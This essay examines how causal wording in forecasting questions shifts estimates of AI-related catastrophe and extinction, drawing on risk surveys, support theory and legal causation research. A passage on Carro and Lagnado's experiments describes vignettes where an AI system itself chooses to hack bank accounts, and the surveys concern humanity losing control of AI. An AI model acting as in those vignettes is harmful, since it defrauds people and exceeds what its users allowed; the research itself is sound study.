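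MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 for 18 of 24 risks if governments and companies carried on as they were. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). With practical, affordable safety measures, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

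These forecasts cover AI through their definitions of the risks. One category is using AI to develop or enhance weapons or otherwise cause mass harm, and another is concentration of power that is "AI-driven". The weapons definition doesn't require that the weapon could not have existed without AI, and it sets no minimum for how much AI helped. If someone refined a virus with a chatbot's advice and released it, and two million people died, the deaths would fit the category even if he could have refined the virus without the chatbot. The definition therefore resembles the "any contribution" reading.

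The study did include questions about "causal influence", but only to judge which people and organisations were responsible for each risk. It defined the term as how far an actor "causes or contributes to" the resulting harm, so a company that made a small contribution would have some influence. The definition helps to rank developers, users and governments, but not to determine whether AI caused a death.

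In the MIT study, an outcome can be catastrophic because of deaths, but also because of more than $100 billion of damage or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms. The 21.5% therefore can't be read as a chance of mass death, and comparing it with the superforecasters' 6% for a million unintended deaths doesn't show that the looser link to AI more than tripled the forecast.

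FRI's panel is a closer comparison because its smaller event has the same $100 billion threshold. Experts gave that event a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and, if it did, a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031, which implies about a 16% chance by 2031. The MIT experts gave a single category a higher chance, 21.5%, even though its threshold for deaths is 20,000 times as large. The intangible harms could explain the difference, and so could the MIT experts being more worried as a group.

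The 24 figures also don't add up to a total, because one event can belong to several categories. An attack on a power grid by someone using a powerful model could count under dangerous capabilities, under cyberattacks and perhaps under competition between developers. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be:

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

If every catastrophe in the other categories also counted under dangerous capabilities, the total would be only 21.5%. A reader would need to know how often the experts had the same event in mind to choose a figure between those two.

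## Controlled experiments on wording

An experiment could separate the effect of a question's wording from the effect of forecasters' opinions. Researchers would write but-for, substantial-contribution and proximate-cause versions of one question about AI and deaths, then randomly assign each forecaster one version. With enough forecasters, the three groups would hold similar views about AI, so the causal wording would explain any difference in their answers larger than chance allows.

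Nobody seems to have published an experiment that varies the causal wording in forecasting questions about deaths caused by AI, so the evidence is indirect. Some surveys have randomly varied other wording in questions about extinction. Psychologists and legal scholars have also tested how people apply causal words to past harms.

### Extinction from AI, or from losing control of it

The closest study is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), from Katja Grace's research group, AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. The paper reports the 2023 answers of 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. The team asked them for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of our species, and varied the wording of the cause. One version named "future AI advances", and another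 "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". A third, new in 2023, added a limit of 100 years to the first. Each researcher saw one version, chosen at random.

| Named cause | Year | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| Human inability to control AI | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| Future AI advances | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
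| Human inability to control AI | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions a further wave in 2024 but gives its results only as "coming soon".

The answers about control look too high. If people can't control advanced AI systems and humanity dies out as a result, then the advances that produced those systems also led to the extinction. Extinction through loss of control is therefore one kind of extinction through AI advances, alongside misuse and accidents:

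P(extinction through loss of control) ≤ P(extinction through AI advances)

Nobody answered both questions, so no individual broke this rule. But if everyone's opinions were consistent with it, the averages of two similar groups would be too, and in both years the averages violated it.

AI Impacts relies on the same rule to defend its headline result. It treats the control question as a more specific version of the problem, so anyone who answers at least 5% to that question must also give AI risk as a whole at least 5%. By that reasoning, the control question's median of 10% would imply a median of at least 10% for AI risk as a whole. But at least half of the people who were asked the general question answered 5% or less.

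Chance is an unlikely explanation for the 2023 gap. The answers had standard deviations of 23 and 26 percentage points, so the standard error of the difference between the means is:

√(23² / 1,321 + 26² / 661) ≈ 1.2 points

The actual difference was 3.2 points, or 2.7 standard errors, and chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The 2022 gap of 4.8 points is weaker evidence because the groups were much smaller, and chance would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time.

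The medians make the effect look bigger than it was. Researchers tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can double when a fairly small group moves from 5% to 10%. Grace and colleagues report that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the version. The 51.4% must come from the control question, since a median of 5% means that at most half of the group answered 10% or higher. So the control wording raised the share of respondents answering at least 10% by at most about ten percentage points.

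### Why a part might get more than the whole

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) offered one possible explanation in *Support Theory*. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. In their theory, the judged probability of a hypothesis A against an alternative B is:

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here s is "support", the strength of the evidence that comes to mind when someone reads the description. Spelling out the ways an event could happen brings more evidence to mind, which raises its support. If A can happen as A₁ or A₂, then:

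s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

When people estimate the probability of each part of a category separately, the total is often higher than the estimate for the whole category. Psychologists call this the unpacking effect. In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, students put the chance that a death in the United States had natural causes at 58%. Other students estimated the causes separately and gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, a total of 73%.

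That explains how the parts can add up to more than the whole, but in the AI survey a single part got a higher estimate than the whole. This requires "future AI advances" to bring less to mind than one of its own components does, which is quite possible. An AI researcher who reads "advances" may think first of better translation software, while "human inability to control" AI points directly to the disaster.

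An older experiment comes closer to the AI result. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some students how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people that year. They asked others how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The average estimates (geometric means) were 2.2% for any flood and 3.1% for one caused by an earthquake. Naming a cause made the deaths seem more likely, even though it excluded floods with any other cause.

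Professional forecasters made the same mistake. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked some participants for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked others for the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a suspension. The first group's average estimate was 0.14%, and the second group's was 0.47%, more than three times as high. Forecasters could therefore give a higher estimate for a question with a vivid causal clause than for a vaguer one that counts more deaths.

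Unlike the flood outcome, the AI survey's outcome includes permanent disempowerment, and permanently losing control of AI is arguably a form of disempowerment already. The control wording may have led people to think about the half of the outcome they found more likely. AI Impacts notes that extinction and disempowerment may bring different causes to mind, and that one can't tell from the answers how much of the probability is for literal extinction. A difference between the answers to these two questions therefore doesn't necessarily reflect a difference in expected deaths.

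The other complication is the word "causing". Suppose a researcher thinks the cause of a disaster is whatever deserves most of the blame. If a company loses control of its AI and everyone dies, he might blame the people who failed to control it and say that AI advances only made the disaster possible. He wouldn't count extinction through loss of control as a case of extinction caused by AI advances, so he could give the first a higher probability than the second without contradicting himself. If many respondents read the question this way, the survey did pick up an effect of causal wording, but we can't tell from the answers alone whether they read it this way or made a reasoning error.

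A new experiment could test two explanations for the gap. One group could see all the main routes (loss of control, misuse, accidents) listed after the words "future AI advances". If unpacking explains the gap, this group's answers should rise to at least the level of the control question. Another group could get a definition that counts AI advances as a cause whenever extinction would not have happened without them. If people's ideas about blame explain the gap, that definition should close it.

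Such a test needs a lot of people if each of them sees only one version. With answers as spread out as in the AI Impacts survey, an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference between two versions, at the usual 5% significance level, requires:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 24² / 3² ≈ 1,000 people per version

The XPT had 169 forecasters. Asking each forecaster all the versions would take far fewer people than asking each only one, because individual optimism and pessimism would cancel out when comparing a forecaster's answers. But forecasters who see all the versions will probably notice how they are related and adjust their answers to fit. Their answers would then show how different they think the events are, but not how they would have read one clause by itself.

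### Wording effects unrelated to cause

Other changes of wording can shift forecasts by much more than the few points a causal clause might. After the XPT, FRI surveyed several hundred members of the public, whose median estimates were a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. These were close to the tournament's figures. FRI then gave the same people some examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Ezra Karger says the medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

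The first is a 750,000-fold fall (0.05 × 15,000,000), which is larger than any causal clause discussed so far could plausibly produce.

The follow-up changed both the examples and the response format, so the separate effect of each is unknown. It also wasn't a randomised comparison, since the same people answered twice. Some of them may not have been making estimates at all, because several chose the lowest number that remained when FRI removed the rarest examples from the list. Karger thinks they may have been badly calibrated, or may just have meant that the risk was very low.

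AI Impacts doubts that its respondents say 5% when they mean one in a million. It points out that someone who wanted to enter a tiny number as a whole percentage would choose 0% or 1%. It also argues that researchers who have thought a lot about the effects of very advanced AI should have come across other rare risks by now and cut their estimates, but their estimates are similar to everyone else's or slightly higher. These are good reasons to doubt that the effect would be as large among AI researchers. FRI had not tried the new format on superforecasters or specialists when Karger gave the interview.

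AI's share of the total risk, calculated from the medians, barely changed between the two surveys. It was 2% / 5% = 40% in the first and 15 / 30 = 50% in the second. This may be partly an accident, because both medians could have landed near the same rare examples. Still, anyone testing causal clauses should keep the response format fixed and compare ratios as well as percentage points.

Smaller effects appear throughout the AI Impacts surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which covers the 2016 wave, reports framing effects in all its prediction questions. In 2023, researchers who were asked for the year matching a given probability expected a 50% chance within 17 years that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Those asked for the probability in a given year put the 50% point 34 years away. When the question was about automating every occupation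 instead of every task, the date for a 50% chance moved from 2047 to 2116, although Grace and colleagues mention other differences between those two sets of questions.

The researchers' answers about very bad outcomes also changed with the format. Besides one of the extinction questions, each researcher got a question that assumed machines could do every task and asked them to divide 100% among possible long-run effects on humanity. On average they gave 9% to "extremely bad" effects, with extinction as the example. That is about seven points below the 16.2% they gave for extinction or disempowerment through AI advances, even though "extremely bad" covers more outcomes and the assumption should have pushed the answer up. Both medians were 5%, so the difference appears only in the means.

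Some wording changes make little difference. When AI Impacts added an example about reducing bias to its definition of "AI safety research", the 1,329 researchers who answered one version or the other gave almost the same views on how much society should prioritise it. Some apparent wording effects come from the sample. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people who had just come to hear a talk about AI killing everyone. They added to the general extinction question an assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and got a median in the 40–60% range.

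### Could language models test a causal clause?

Language models would be cheap test subjects for experiments on wording. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gave the "future AI advances" question to 241 models from 33 developers. He ran each model five times at each of up to seven levels of reasoning, and started all 3,330 calls on one day. The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The middle 90% of AI researchers answered between 0% and 70%.

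Kauk used only one wording and suggests varying it in future work. Adding two more causal clauses would bring the total to about 10,000 calls. Comparing each model's answers across the wordings should make small differences visible. The five-run averages had a reliability of 0.85, so about 15% of the variation between them was noise. If a clause moved most models in a similar way, a study of this size could detect an average shift of roughly half a percentage point. With the same number of people, each seeing one version, the shift would have to be many times larger to be detected.

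It's less clear what such a shift would mean. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations, so Kauk thinks they are probably repeating an average of what people have written. Hardly anyone has published forecasts under different causal clauses, so the models have little to repeat. A model might lower its answer for "proximate cause" because it has read many court judgments in which that phrase limited liability. The lower answer would then reflect legal writing, and superforecasters might not react in the same way.

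Support theory suggests that another difference between the prompt and the researchers' question could matter. The prompt listed four possible causes of the catastrophe, with examples, and asked the models to choose the most likely. The models therefore read about bioterrorism, autonomous weapons and power-seeking AI before giving a probability, while the researchers saw only the question. The models' 10% matches the researchers' median for the control wording, and 88% of the models' answers named loss of control as the main cause. The match could be a coincidence, or the list could have affected the models much as the control wording affected people. Running the models again without the list would help test this and would cost very little.

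Models could be more useful for finding unclear wording than for predicting people's forecasts. A question writer could describe a few dozen deaths, such as those from a pathogen that someone made with AI advice, and have several models decide whether each one counts under the causation clause. If the models disagreed, the clause would need more work before anyone forecast on it. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the clause is clear, because models with similar training data may share a misreading.

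Researchers can also check models' forecasts for contradictions, such as a higher probability for the proximate-cause version of a question than for the but-for version, which counts all the same deaths and possibly more. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) develops tests of this kind. Its instructions for generating questions rule out subjective terms like "significant", and that rule would also exclude "substantial" and "major".

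### How people use causal words

Most research on causal language has studied jurors and other members of the public. James Macleod (2019), in *Ordinary Causation*, tested the Supreme Court's view in *Burrage* that "results from" and "because of" ordinarily mean but-for causation. He gave members of the public short scenarios based on the kinds of cases the Court had decided and asked whether phrases like these applied. Many accepted the phrases even when the harm would have happened anyway.

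Forecasters may therefore read a question about deaths that "result from" AI more broadly than a lawyer would. The hypothetical forecaster who gave a 15% chance of 1,000 deaths under a but-for clause would give 18% if she also counted deaths in which AI helped a killer who would have succeeded without it. She could give either forecast for a "result from" question, depending on how she read it.

For *Making Legal Language Understandable* (1979), Robert and Veda Charrow played recordings of standard California jury instructions to 35 people who had been called for jury duty and had them paraphrase each one. About 23% misunderstood "proximate cause", with some taking it to mean "approximate cause" or "estimated cause". Few superforecasters would make that mistake, because they are used to looking up unfamiliar terms. But they couldn't learn from a dictionary whether a question writer meant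 directness or foreseeability.

Even people who understand the term may not apply it as a neutral test of closeness. In *Proximate Cause Explained*, Joshua Knobe and Scott Shapiro (2021) argue that judgements of proximate cause depend partly on whether someone broke a rule. They draw on earlier experiments, including one by Knobe and Ben Fraser. Participants read about a university department that keeps pens for its administrative staff. Professors aren't supposed to take them, but they do. One morning a professor and an assistant each take a pen, and later nobody can find one to write down an important message. Both contributed equally to the shortage, but most participants said that the professor had caused the problem.

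Knobe and Shapiro think that judges reason in a similar way when they decide real cases. If so, legal training doesn't remove the effect, and forecasting experience may not either. The effect would also make the meaning of a proximate-cause question change over time. An AI company that releases a model without testing it for dangerous biological knowledge may break no rule today. If by 2040 every company has to run those tests, a resolver may be more likely to call an untested model the cause of an outbreak, even if the chain of events is the same.

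Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five experiments on AI itself, with participants from Britain and the United States. In their scenarios, a person and an AI system both play a part in hacking bank accounts. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far each had caused the losses, and also how likely the losses would have been without each of them. In one experiment the researchers varied who made the decisions:

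| Who decided | AI as cause | Person as cause | Likelihood of losses without the AI | Likelihood of losses without the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person chose the goal and the method | 62 | 82 | 22 | 24 |
| Person chose the goal, AI chose to hack | 80 | 51 | 19 | 41 |
| AI chose the goal and the method | 78 | 48 | 29 | 48 |

People's idea of a cause clearly includes more than whether something made a difference. In the first row, participants thought the losses were about equally unlikely without the AI or without the person. A but-for test would treat the two alike, but participants rated the person 20 points higher as a cause. When the AI chose the method, its rating as a cause rose by 17 points, although the estimated likelihood of the losses without it hardly changed.

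Independence seems to explain part of the difference. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the order to hack and a person carried it out, the person was rated about 84 as a cause, compared with 62 for an AI that carried out the same order from a person. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI under instructions as less free to refuse. Some question writers seem to share this intuition, since the Metaculus malfunction questions exclude disasters that a human told the AI to cause.

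Ratings also depended on how the AI was described. In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model that planned the hack and a separate tool that carried it out. When the user had only asked for money, the user's rating as a cause fell from 51 to 25, even though the user's actions were the same. Adding the AI's developer to the story also lowered the user's rating, significantly so when the user had only asked for money, but left the AI's about the same. Participants rated the developer at about 78 when it had found the danger in testing and released the system anyway.

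So a resolver's ruling could depend on how many possible causes the investigators' report lists separately. If the report on an AI-assisted attack has separate chapters on the model, the tool that ran its code and the company that released both, a resolver who goes by intuition may see the attacker as less of a cause than if the report had grouped all three as "the AI". That could change the ruling from No to Yes if the question asks whether AI was "the primary cause".

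None of these participants had to predict anything or apply a written definition, and the scenarios were about money, not deaths. Trained forecasters working from an explicit but-for clause would probably follow it more closely than Carro and Lagnado's participants followed their own counterfactual judgements. The Istanbul result is a reason for some caution about how much training helps, though each of those forecasters saw only one version. In FRI's *Roots of Disagreement* study, where participants forecast related events together and could revise their answers, very few contradictions remained.

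When the clause contains only a verb, the forecaster's own training matters less, because she also has to predict how the resolver will decide, and the resolver may share the participants' intuitions.
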